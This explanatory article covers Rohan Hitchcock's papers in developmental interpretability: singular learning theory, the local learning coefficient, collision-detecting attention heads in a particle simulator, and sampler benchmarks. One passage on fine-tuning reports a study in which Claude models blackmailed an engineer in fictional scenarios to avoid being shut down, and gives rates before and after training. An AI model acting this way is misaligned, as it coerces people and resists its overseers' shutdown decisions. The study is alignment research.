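# Rohan Hitchcock and the developmental interpretability research agenda

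## What developmental interpretability claims and how Hitchcock came to it

Developmental interpretability is a research program in AI safety that aims to work out what a neural network has learned by studying how it changed during training. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Most interpretability researchers look for parts of the finished network that do a recognisable job. Developmental researchers save copies of the network during training and look for the points at which such parts form, much as an embryologist explains an adult animal by following the embryo. Their main tool comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years.

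Rohan Hitchcock came to the program from doctoral research on machine learning for physics simulation and has contributed two papers to it. In *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) trained a network to simulate colliding particles and compared the growth of its internal parts with what one would expect from the program. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested the program's central measurement on networks for which mathematicians already know the correct value.

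### The agenda of 2023

Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, drew up the program in 2023 with the researchers who went on to found Timaeus, a nonprofit. It grew out of a meeting between specialists in SLT and people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. According to the short overview *Developmental Interpretability*, the goal is to build tools that would let researchers notice when a network is abruptly acquiring a dangerous capability, find where this is happening, understand it and stop it. That goal depends on a chain of five claims, some much better supported than others.

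The chain begins with the empirical claim that networks acquire much of their internal structure in phase transitions, which are comparatively sudden changes in a network's behaviour or internal organisation. One of the founders' main examples was the induction head. Attention heads are components of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and they move information from one position in a text to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a surname has followed a first name once, the model expects the same surname the next time the first name appears. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form within a short window of training, and that the model abruptly gets better at using its context in the same window. The founders' working hypothesis was that enough structure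 forms in transitions to make them a sensible unit of study, not that networks learn everything this way. In *Developmental Interpretability*, a description of the field for applicants, the research training program MATS summarises the idea as "phase transitions organize learning".

The next claim is that such a transition changes the geometry of the loss landscape near the network's parameters. The loss landscape is the loss as a surface over all possible parameter settings, with the good settings at the bottom of valleys. The link between transitions and geometry follows from Watanabe's theorems for an idealised Bayesian learner, but it is a conjecture for a network that learns in the ordinary way, by taking many small downhill steps.

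The program's particular appeal is its claim that researchers can measure the change in geometry without knowing in advance which structure has formed. Testing for a specific mechanism, such as induction heads, requires someone to have thought of that mechanism first, whereas a geometric measurement needs only the parameters, the loss and some data. As Hitchcock and Hoogland recount, Watanabe proved that, under technical conditions, a certain estimate of the geometry is right on average in the limit of unlimited data. Their benchmark addresses the practical question of whether the algorithms that produce this estimate work on real networks.

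The rest of the agenda consisted largely of hopes. Once researchers knew when a transition took place, they would compare the network just before and just after it to work out what had formed. In the modest version, people testing a model would use the measurement to decide when and where to look. In the ambitious version, developers would stop training when a dangerous structure started to appear, or steer training so that it never did. The case for concentrating on transitions is strongest here, because an observer can foresee trouble by extrapolating while a network changes gradually, but extrapolation fails when the change is sudden.

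*DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, an introduction to the theory from the program's early days, makes a similar distinction. It says that Watanabe has rigorously proved the core theorems, but calls their meaning for modern deep learning and for alignment "still speculative".

### Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

The relevant geometry is how flat the valleys of the loss are. If a model has a single parameter x and its loss is L = x², the minimum is at x = 0 and the loss curves upward on both sides. If the loss is instead L = x⁴, the minimum is still at x = 0, but the bottom of the valley is much flatter, and the second derivative (12x²) is zero there. Such a minimum is called degenerate. With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and a minimum is degenerate when the Hessian is singular, which means that in at least one direction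 the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than a quadratic.

Curvature doesn't distinguish between degenerate minima, since the second derivative at the minimum is zero for both x⁴ and x⁶. A better measure is the width of the range of x in which the loss stays below a small tolerance ε. This width is 2ε^(1/2) for x² and 2ε^(1/4) for x⁴.

| Tolerance ε | Width for L = x² | Width for L = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
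| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance shrinks by a factor of a hundred, the first range shrinks tenfold and the second only about threefold. The difference comes from the exponent of ε, which is called the local learning coefficient (LLC) and written λ. It is 1/2 for x² and 1/4 for x⁴, and a lower value means more degeneracy.

For a network with d parameters, the width becomes a volume in d-dimensional space. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by no more than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows the law

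V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the LLC, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. Often m is 1, and the logarithm drops out. In that case, halving the tolerance divides the volume of acceptable settings by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a setting that good. In this sense, a network with a low LLC is simple, however many parameters it has.

In classical statistics, λ = d/2 when the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, because each direction contributes a factor of ε^(1/2) to the volume and the product is ε^(d/2). The constant c is then inversely proportional to the square root of the Hessian's determinant. At a degenerate minimum the determinant is zero, so the formula for c would require dividing by zero, and the quadratic approximation behind it no longer determines how the volume shrinks.

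Neural networks have degenerate minima because different parameter settings so often give the same function. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b, and has to learn to return its input unchanged. Any pair with ab = 1 does this perfectly, so the best settings form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the function. Only moving across the curve does, so λ is 1/2, whereas the classical formula with d = 2 gives 1. If the network has to learn to return zero, the best settings are all pairs with ab = 0, which form a cross. At the centre of the cross λ is again 1/2, but m is 2, so the logarithm appears. A network with a single multiplier could compute exactly the same functions and would have an ordinary, non-degenerate minimum, so the degeneracy comes from how the parameters combine. Real networks have an enormous number of such redundancies.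 Hitchcock and colleagues point out that in every non-trivial neural network architecture the minima are degenerate and not isolated from one another.

### Why the theory predicts transitions

The volume law leads to the prediction that learning can proceed in jumps. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings rather than choosing one, and updates that distribution, the posterior, as data arrive. After n data points, a setting with loss L has a weight proportional to e^(−nL), ignoring the learner's initial preferences.

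Consider a region of parameter space whose best settings have loss L and local learning coefficient λ. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best have negligible weight, so what matters is the volume at a tolerance of 1/n. By the volume law this is roughly n^(−λ). The total weight of the region is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy, a term from physics:

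F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner concentrates on the region where F is lowest. The first term of F penalises errors and the second penalises complexity, and they grow at different rates.

In an invented example, region A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while region B has a slightly lower loss of 0.49 but an LLC of 30. After 1,000 data points, the free energies are about 569 for A and 697 for B, and practically all the probability is in A. After 100,000, they are about 50,115 and 49,345, and practically all of it is in B. The changeover comes near 19,800 data points and is quick, with the odds going from about 150 to 1 for A to 150 to 1 for B over a span of about 1,100 points. This is a phase transition in the strict sense used in SLT. In a classical model, every region has the same λ, namely d/2, so the complexity term favours none of them and this trade-off between fit and complexity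 cannot arise.

Training time does not appear in the formula. The variable n counts data points for an idealised learner that considers all parameter settings at once, whereas a training run follows a single path through the landscape. The program's founders acknowledged this gap, but conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still transitions in the sense of SLT, because the same landscape shapes both the posterior and the path.

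Some early support for the conjecture came from a model small enough to work out by hand. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a miniature network that must store more features than it has dimensions. They found that the same critical points of the landscape organised both the Bayesian transitions and the plateaus of ordinary training, and that both kinds of learning moved from high loss and low complexity towards low loss and high complexity. This is good evidence for the conjecture in a model whose landscape is almost fully understood, but it leaves open whether larger networks behave the same way.

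### Evidence from language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, studied this question in a language model. They trained a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters on ordinary text and estimated its LLC at many points during training. They placed the boundaries between stages where the LLC curve levelled off, then examined each stage with separate tests of behaviour and internal structure. The stages corresponded to changes in the model's behaviour and structure. Its predictions first reflected which word fragments tend to follow which, and then longer common phrases. It next developed heads that attend to the preceding position, which induction heads need as an input, and then the induction heads themselves.

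The same study included a much smaller transformer trained to infer a linear relation from examples in its input. Its training also fell into stages, but in some of them the LLC decreased along with the loss. The free-energy formula alone does not explain this. A region with both lower loss and lower complexity has lower free energy at any amount of data, so an ideal Bayesian learner would favor it from the start. If the measurements are right, something about the path of training itself determines when the network reaches that region. Hoogland and colleagues called their overall evidence suggestive, which seems fair, because they showed that geometry and structure change at the same time but not that either drives the other.

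The LLC of a whole network also doesn't show where in the network a change has happened. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) addressed this with the parameter-restricted LLC, which is computed for one component at a time while every other parameter is held fixed. They applied it to each of the 16 attention heads in a two-layer language model of the same design and tracked the values through training. Heads with similar functions had curves of similar shape, so the heads could be partly sorted by function from the geometry alone. The analysis also led them to a previously undescribed circuit in which heads work together to predict common multi-part phrases.

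That last finding matters for the claim that one can measure without knowing what to look for. Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to mark the stage boundaries, but they relied largely on tests for structures already known from other research to identify what had formed. The phrase circuit comes closer to a discovery, though it is benign and was found in a model that is tiny by the standards of 2025. Researchers have since moved to larger models, and Hitchcock and Hoogland mention useful interpretability results in language models of up to 100 million parameters.

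### Hitchcock's route into the program

Hitchcock came to AI safety from another field. The University of Melbourne's *Rohan Hitchcock* page lists a doctoral thesis titled "Beyond the Black Box: Developing physically informed ML architectures for accelerating particle based models", supervised by Jonathan Manton. Engineers use particle-based models to simulate materials such as sand or grain. Computing the motion of every particle is slow, and a trained network can replace part of that computation. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the research with a scholarship.

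The first paper came out of this setting. Its five authors all worked at the University of Melbourne or at Data61, CSIRO's data science arm, and none worked at Timaeus. According to the paper, Hitchcock implemented the method, ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote the first draft, and the four co-authors advised. Hitchcock and colleagues published it at XAI4Science, a workshop of the 2025 ICLR machine learning conference. They applied the parameter-restricted LLC from Wang and colleagues to attention heads that pass information between particles instead of words. The paper was an outside test of the program, by people with no stake in its success, on a task far from the language models that had supplied most of the evidence.

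How Hitchcock first encountered SLT is not documented, but Murfet worked at the same university. A seminar schedule from metauni, a community of scholars that meets on the game platform Roblox, lists a Rohan Hitchcock for an introduction to statistical mechanics and Murfet for a seminar on SLT. The schedule gives no affiliation, so this may be a different Rohan Hitchcock.

Hitchcock wrote the second paper, first posted in July 2025, with Jesse Hoogland, one of the program's founders and one of the people behind Timaeus. The current version lists both authors at Resolution, a newer organisation, and also lists Hitchcock at Melbourne and CSIRO.

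Researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026. They launched it as Sequent but renamed it two weeks later because, according to Resolution, they discovered a start-up with the same name. The new name refers in part to the resolution of singularities, the technique from algebraic geometry that mathematicians use to calculate learning coefficients exactly. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, oversees the research directors, and Murfet and Hoogland are on the founding team. At launch, Resolution announced plans for 40 to 80 staff within two years and initial funding of 100 to 150 million dollars.

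Developmental interpretability has a more modest place in the announcement than it had in the 2023 agenda. It is one of several lines of research, and the founders concede that all of them could fail. They expect SLT to show when to intervene during training, and they look to other methods, such as having AI systems debate each other under human supervision, to settle what behaviour to aim for. The announcement gives the views of the founders it names, and Hitchcock is not one of them. Hitchcock's own views of the program are known from the two papers.

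## Observing attention heads form in a particle simulator

Hitchcock and colleagues chose a task whose physics they knew completely. A network that simulates colliding particles must detect which particles are touching, so the researchers could look for the parts of the network that do this, record when they formed, and check whether the loss landscape changed at the same time.

### The simulator and the network

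The simulator models a two-dimensional box, 28 particle diameters wide and 14 high, in which 64 identical particles fall under gravity and collide. Colliding particles can overlap slightly, and a spring-like force proportional to the overlap pushes them apart while damping removes energy. The particles have usually come to rest after 1,024 short time steps. The network receives the position and velocity of every particle and must predict them one time step later.

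The network is a transformer with four blocks of eight attention heads each. Every particle has its own internal representation, and a head updates it with information from the other particles, weighted by attention scores. These scores can add up to less than one, so a head can give little weight to all the other particles when none is close. The researchers built gravity and the equations of motion into the last step, so the network only has to supply the acceleration from collisions. Information passes between particles only through attention, so the network can't resolve collisions between them without it.

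Hitchcock and colleagues trained this network five times, for 64,000 steps each, and never showed it the same example twice. When they fed the trained networks their own output for 1,000 steps, the simulations stayed stable and lost energy at about the right rate.

### Three measurements

The collision detection score is the average attention that a head gives to particles within a small fixed radius. It ranges from 0, for a head that never attends to close neighbours, to 1, for a head that attends only to them.

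The attention-distance correlation, c, follows a head's development more finely. For each pair of particles, the researchers computed the correlation between their distance and the attention one gives the other, across many simulated states. They then averaged over all pairs:

c = 1/(N² − N) · Σ corr(d_ij, a_ij).

Here N is the number of particles, d_ij is the distance between particles i and j, and a_ij is the attention score the head gives to j when it updates i. A head that favours close particles has a negative c, so the researchers used the absolute value, |c|. The idea comes from statistical physics, where correlation functions often reveal a qualitative change in a material.

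The third measurement is each head's parameter-restricted LLC, the only one of the three that requires no idea of what the head does.

### Heads that detect collisions

By the end of training, the 160 heads of the five runs had separated into clusters. One dense cluster had collision detection scores of about 0.95 and another had scores near zero. Several smaller clusters lay between about 0.3 and 0.8. The heads in these smaller clusters detect collisions only under certain conditions. For example, one with a score of 0.78 seemed to do so only once the particles had settled. Every run produced both full and partial detectors, none of them in the first block. Even the full detectors behave strangely for some particles, often those near the top, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

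In all but six of the collision detection heads, |c| followed a decreasing power law at the end of its development, which appears as a downward-sloping straight line on a log-log plot. Four of the six exceptions were in the same block of the same run. No head without collision detection followed a power law. The researchers fitted power laws to 44 heads, which implies that about 50 of the 160 heads detected collisions.

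The correlation weakens as a head improves, probably because a good detector ignores all particles that aren't touching, whether they are near or far, so distance alone predicts less of its attention.

The LLC levelled off over the same stretches of training. Hitchcock and colleagues could show this only for some heads, because they found no single sampler setting that worked for every head throughout training.

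In one run, a head in the third block developed in two stages, first detecting collisions only near the floor of the box and later detecting them almost everywhere.

| | Partial detection | Full detection |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps in the fit | 4,352 to 12,032 | 14,976 to 64,000 |
| Fitted exponent | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| R² of the fit | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Fall in the correlation's size, on the fitted curve | 0.30 to 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.19 |
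| LLC | Brief plateau | Higher plateau |

R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for. Other heads, which had a single power law, showed no such intermediate plateau in the LLC. This is the study's best evidence that geometry and function change together, though it comes from one head.

### How degeneracy could produce a power law

The proposed explanation uses a theorem that the Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved around 1960. Let f be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. In an idealised form of training called gradient flow, the parameters move continuously downhill at a speed equal to the slope. How fast they arrive depends on how quickly the slope fades as f approaches zero. For a broad class of smooth functions, Łojasiewicz showed that near a minimum

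slope ≥ C · f^θ,

where C is a positive constant and θ is at least 1/2 and less than 1. The smallest θ for which this holds is the Łojasiewicz exponent of the minimum. A larger θ means that the slope can fade sooner.

Under gradient flow, f falls at a rate equal to the square of the slope, which is at least C² · f^(2θ). If θ is 1/2, that rate is proportional to f itself, and f decays exponentially. If θ is larger, the rate fades faster than f does, and the guaranteed decay is only a power of time, t^(−1/(2θ−1)). A second inequality of Łojasiewicz's bounds the distance to the nearest minimum by a constant times f^(1−θ). Together they imply that the distance shrinks at least as fast as t^(−α), where

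α = (1 − θ)/(2θ − 1).

For f = x², the slope is 2x, or 2f^(1/2), so θ is 1/2. For f = x⁴, the slope is 4x³, or 4f^(3/4), so θ is 3/4 and α is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. Starting from x = 1, gradient flow gives x = e^(−2t) for f = x² and x = 1/√(1 + 8t) for f = x⁴.

| Remaining distance | Time for f = x² | Time for f = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1/4 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| 1/8 | 1.04 | 7.9 |
| 1/16 | 1.39 | 31.9 |

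In the quadratic valley every halving takes the same time. In the flatter one, each takes four times as long as the one before.

Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that a forming collision detection head moves through a flat valley of this kind, which they call a degenerate "effective potential". If so, any reasonably smooth measurement of the network, such as c, would also approach its final value at a power-law rate. On this account, the head that went from partial to full detection moved from one effective potential to another with a different degeneracy.

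Flat directions alone don't slow learning in this way. In the earlier example of a network with two multipliers, a and b, the loss rises quadratically on either side of the curve ab = 1, so θ is 1/2 and the network converges exponentially. At the centre of the cross ab = 0, θ is 3/4. Gradient flow reaches the centre only if a and b start equal in size. From any other start it ends on one of the arms, where convergence is again exponential. The authors argue that power laws should appear in other networks because all non-trivial networks have degenerate landscapes, but this example shows that degeneracy isn't sufficient, because training also has to lead to the right kind of degenerate point.

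### How well the explanation fits the data

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, and it applies to gradient flow. The researchers instead trained with Adam, a common algorithm that takes noisy steps based on small batches of data and rescales them for each parameter. So they present their account as a hypothesis about a "stochastic version" of the theorem.

The fit also doesn't match the theorem, which concerns the gap between a measurement and its final value. They fitted a power law to |c| itself, which treats the final value as zero. A finished collision detector still favours close particles, so its correlation should settle at a nonzero value. An exponential approach to a nonzero value would also produce a curve that falls and then flattens.

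The fits can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because none covers even a fivefold increase in training time. In the full-detection stage of the head described above, |c| falls by only about 11% on the fitted curve. Over such a small change, a power law is almost indistinguishable from a simple logarithmic decline, so a high R² is weak evidence for one over the other. The R² values for all the heads range from 0.53 to 0.98. For 17 of the 44 heads, the fitted stretch ends before training does, in one case after fewer than 900 steps. The authors describe the power law as lasting until training ends or the correlation stops changing, but a true power law towards zero would slow down without stopping.

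The two measures of degeneracy also give opposite results. Taken at face value, the fitted exponents α = 0.32 and α = 0.08 correspond to θ of about 0.80 and 0.93, so by this measure the head became more degenerate when it moved to full detection. But its LLC rose, which means it became less degenerate. Both quantities can rise together. Suppose the loss changes from x⁴, with a second parameter y having no effect, to x⁶ + y². Then θ rises from 3/4 to 5/6 because the flattest direction in which the loss still rises has become flatter, and the LLC rises from 1/4 to 2/3 because y now matters. The authors say that the relation between the two quantities is complex and not fully understood. Until someone works it out for these heads, the power laws and the LLC curves are separate observations that coincide but don't confirm each other.

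The researchers established only a coincidence in time, but it is informative because it recurred across many heads and five separate runs. They did not change the degeneracy of a head to see whether its development changed. No one has observed an effective potential directly. Doing so would mean estimating θ from the landscape around a head and then checking whether it predicts the exponent of that head's power law.

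### The comparison with magnets

Power laws also appear in physics at second-order phase transitions, where a system changes character without a jump. When a magnet warms to a certain temperature, its magnetisation falls smoothly to zero. Hitchcock and colleagues work through a simplified magnet, a version of the Ising model in which many tiny magnets point either up or down and each affects all the others. Near the critical temperature, the free energy as a function of the magnetisation m behaves, up to constants, like

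r · m²/2 + m⁴/4,

where r is the relative distance from the critical temperature. At r = 0 the quadratic term vanishes and only the flat m⁴ remains, the same degenerate shape that slows gradient flow. Just below the critical temperature, the magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance from it.

However, the magnet's power law relates its state to temperature, while the heads' power law describes change over time. The magnet also has to be near its critical temperature, and nobody has identified an equivalent quantity in training. The authors add that the magnet calculation relies on isolated minima, which neural networks don't have. They find the comparison interesting mainly because c correlates a property of the network with a property of the simulated material, which suggests treating the two as one coupled system. In this experiment the coupling runs only one way, because the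 network doesn't affect the particles it learns from.

### Early training and fine-tuning

If a quantity falls as t^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as much training. That is twice as much for α = 1 and about 8.7 times as much for α = 0.32. For α = 0.08 it is several thousand times as much, so in practice the quantity has stopped falling.

Hitchcock and colleagues infer that structures that form early will end up much better formed than those that form late. With α = 0.32, a structure that entered its power law at step 4,000 would have closed nearly 60% of its remaining gap by step 64,000, while one that entered at step 32,000 would have closed only 20%. If they are right, developers should encourage good structures and suppress bad ones early in training. But this calculation measures time from the start of training. The theorem also allows time to be measured from when a structure enters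 its valley, in which case late structures would catch up faster. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the quality of early and late heads, but they report no such comparison. They also studied each head in isolation, so they don't know how an early structure affects the ones that form after it.

Their other inference concerns fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose or improves its behaviour. If structures change as slowly as a power law implies, a small amount of extra training should hardly alter them. This would matter for safety, because developers rely on fine-tuning to correct unwanted behaviour. But they acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that fine-tuning uses different data and so has a different loss landscape. The theorem describes how slowly a network approaches a minimum of its original loss, and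 it doesn't cover how strongly the network resists a new one. In a flat valley the original loss resists movement only weakly, so a new loss might move the parameters quite easily.

Recent work on Anthropic's Claude models shows that fine-tuning can change behaviour narrowly or broadly, depending on the data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens (fragments of text) of similar scenarios in which the AI refused to misbehave. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. However, training on test-like scenarios did not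 reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

Kutasov and colleagues matched the improvement on the test by training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas. This model also did better in a broader assessment. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's intended character, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the character documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

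The test-like data did not help elsewhere, as one would expect if fine-tuning left the underlying structures alone. The advice data is harder to reconcile with that view, since a small amount of training on it changed behaviour in a very different setting. But Kutasov and colleagues measured the models' behaviour, not their internals, and say they lack a full mechanistic explanation. Fine-tuning might have built new structures or only changed when existing ones are used. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, likewise lists anticipating how training will shape alignment among the things Anthropic still needs interpretability for. Hitchcock and colleagues' inference about fine-tuning concerns internal structures, and it remains untested at that level.

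### An earlier signal than the LLC

In the head with two stages, the power law in |c| was clear well before the LLC levelled off, and the switch between stages was sharper in |c| than in the LLC. Hitchcock and colleagues suggest that tracking the behaviour of components may reveal new structures earlier than the LLC does. This is awkward for developmental interpretability, because the LLC is the program's own instrument.

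Estimating the LLC also took far more computation. For this head, each estimate covered one moment in training and used eight sampler runs of 10,000 steps, with 256 examples per step. That is about 20 million examples, five times as many as the network processed in all of its training.

The comparison is less damaging to the LLC than it looks, because the researchers designed c for a network they knew had to detect collisions, while the LLC requires no such knowledge. Some of the difference in sharpness may also come from the smoothing they applied to the LLC curves. They identified the power laws by inspecting plots of completed runs, whereas someone monitoring a network during training would have to wait until enough of the straight line had appeared to recognise it. The result makes a good case for targeted measurements that take little compute when the danger is already known, but these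 don't replace the LLC when it isn't.

### A follow-up that changes the training data

In November 2026, the same five authors returned to the simulator in a third paper from Hitchcock, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). To measure how a network responds to small changes in its data, they gave each simulated state x a weight proportional to e^(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total force of all collisions in that state. A positive h emphasises states with many or forceful collisions, and h = 0 leaves the data unchanged. The susceptibility is, up to a scale factor, the rate at which the expected loss changes with h, averaged over parameter settings near the current one. These settings come from a sampler like the one used for the LLC.

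When the researchers restricted the sampling to the attention heads, the susceptibility was positive early in training, meaning that more emphasis on collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative just as the network's errors on colliding particles began to fall quickly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat. As with c, the researchers had to choose a suitable quantity in advance, though trying many candidates takes little extra computation once the sampling is done.

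This is another coincidence in time, but the paper's other experiment included an intervention. The researchers trained a transformer with about 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty sites in which a connected path of filled sites runs from bottom to top. To make the training grids, they filled each site with a probability, called h in this experiment, that varied between grids, and then discarded grids without a path. The susceptibility suggested that sparser grids (low h) would be most useful for learning to form paths. To isolate this effect, they had to look only at the loss on critical sites, which must be filled for a path to remain possible.

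The researchers then retrained the network on different mixtures. As predicted, it learned to form paths faster with more sparse grids and slower with more dense ones. Simpler indicators, such as the loss or the size of its gradient, did not predict this as cleanly. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in time because the researchers made a prediction and changed the training to test it. The result supports using susceptibilities to choose data, at least in this artificial task. The experiment did not test whether degeneracy causes the power laws in the collision detection heads.

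## Testing whether the loss landscape can be measured reliably

Every LLC quoted so far for a language model or a particle simulator is an estimate, because the only known exact method is intractable for such networks. A curve that levels off while a structure forms might therefore reflect either the landscape or a fault in the estimation algorithm. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the algorithms on networks whose LLC mathematicians can calculate exactly.

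### How a sampler estimates the LLC

Measuring a volume directly in a space with a million dimensions is hopeless. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, proposed estimating the LLC from an average that a computer can approximate:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w₀)).

Here w₀ is the parameter setting under study, L_n is the average loss on n data points, and E is an average over settings w near w₀. Each setting counts in proportion to

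e^(−nβL_n(w)) · e^(−(γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

This is the posterior from the free-energy calculation with two changes. The inverse temperature β scales the weight of the data, making this a tempered posterior, and a Gaussian term centred on w₀, with strength γ, keeps distant valleys out of the average.

Two simple valleys, L = x² and L = x⁴, show why the formula works. If the pull is negligible, their average losses are 1/(2nβ) and 1/(4nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the correct LLCs, 1/2 and 1/4. The estimate is lower when the parameters can move further without raising the loss much.

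To compute the average, researchers use a sampler, an algorithm that wanders through parameter space and visits settings in roughly the right proportions. The basic one is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w₀ and repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ·g + γ(w − w₀)] + √ε·η,

where g is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, ε is the step size and η is fresh Gaussian noise. Apart from the noise and the pull, this is an ordinary training step, so it costs about as much. The researchers discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.

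### Why the usual guarantees fail

SGLD approximates a continuous random motion that, given enough time, visits every setting in the correct proportion. A computer has to simulate this motion in finite steps, and proofs that the stepwise version also converges assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly. Many of these proofs require a constant α such that the gradients at two points never differ by more than α times the distance between the points.

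Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that this assumption fails for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by several matrices in turn. With N layers, each entry of the combined matrix is a polynomial of degree N in the parameters, so the squared error has degree 2N and its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The assumption allows the linear growth of a one-layer network's gradient, but with two or more layers the gradient grows at least cubically and no constant α exists. The other standard assumption, which also limits how fast the gradient grows, fails for the same reason.

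The sampler can diverge even in one dimension. Without the noise and the pull, a step on L = x² multiplies x by 1 − εnβ, so with a small enough ε the sampler converges to the minimum from any starting point. On L = x⁴, a step multiplies x by 1 − 2εnβx². If x² is larger than 1/(εnβ), the sampler overshoots to a point further out on the other side, and its next step is larger still. Reducing ε moves this threshold outwards but never removes it. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden that the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, the full-data version of SGLD, diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

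An LLC estimate, however, needs samples only from near w₀. In the x⁴ valley with ε = 10⁻⁴ and nβ = 72,400, the danger zone begins about 0.37 from the minimum, where the posterior density is e^(−1,381) times its peak. A sampler that starts at the minimum will not get there in any realistic run. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore want researchers to judge samplers by their local accuracy, even if global convergence is out of reach.

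They have no theorem that guarantees local accuracy either. The calculation for a single valley doesn't carry over to a real network, which has many directions, some steep and some flat. Watanabe's result about the estimator assumes a bounded parameter space, but the Gaussian pull makes distant settings less likely without excluding them. They consider determining the sampler's "effective support", the region it covers in practice, a central open problem.

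Other research finds that samplers work better than theory can explain. According to *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026), guarantees about how long a sampler takes to settle become uninformative at around 100 parameters, but its tests on deep nonlinear networks suggest that sampling is reliable enough to be scientifically useful. One partial explanation is that the relevant quantities depend on the network's outputs, which have far fewer degrees of freedom than its parameters. Still, the paper says that equilibration "can not be taken for granted".

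### Networks with known answers

Deep linear networks make a good test because they compute only what a single matrix could, yet their minima are degenerate, like those of the earlier network with two multipliers. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient in 2024. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, showed that this coefficient is half the codimension of the set of perfect settings, where the codimension is the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of that set.

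A network with two 2×2 layers that has to learn to return zero has 8 parameters, so a non-degenerate minimum would have an LLC of 4. But two nonzero matrices can have a product of zero. If one layer has rank one, three numbers describe it, and two more describe the ways the other layer can cancel it. These zero-loss settings form a five-dimensional set, with codimension 3, so the LLC is 3/2. That is the lowest LLC for this network, and it is also the LLC when both layers are zero. If one layer is invertible, the other has to be zero, and the LLC is 2.

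The benchmark uses n = 10⁶ and β = 1/ln n, so nβ is about 72,400. The average loss, measured as negative log-likelihood, should be only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ above the minimum for an LLC of 3/2 and about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ above it for an LLC of 4. In a network this small, the estimate therefore depends on very small differences in loss.

Furman and Lau (2024) ran an earlier test of this kind in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They ran SGLD on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement with Aoyagi's formula. On a small nonlinear network, SGLD also agreed with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. But the formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect settings, while they measured it at a randomly chosen one. They expected the two values to be close but said they weren't certain.

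The first version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark generated its networks in the same way. The current version removes the uncertainty by using two kinds of minimum with known local values:

- **Special parameters** are the most degenerate minima, where many sheets of perfect settings meet. Every layer keeps the same directions and sends the rest to zero. Their LLC is the lowest possible, so Aoyagi's formula applies.
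- **Generic parameters** are randomly chosen minima, which are less degenerate on average. Each layer keeps a random selection of directions. To find the LLC, the researchers have to identify all the relevant sheets by solving a series of optimisation problems, which becomes infeasible for large networks.

In both cases they then applied random changes of basis, which make the matrices look less artificial without changing the LLC.

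### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD with four variants.

| Sampler | Difference from SGLD |
|---|---|
| RMSPropSGLD | Takes smaller steps for parameters whose recent gradients are large |
| AdamSGLD | Does the same, and also smooths the gradient over recent steps |
| SGHMC | Adds momentum and friction |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum and adjusts the friction automatically |

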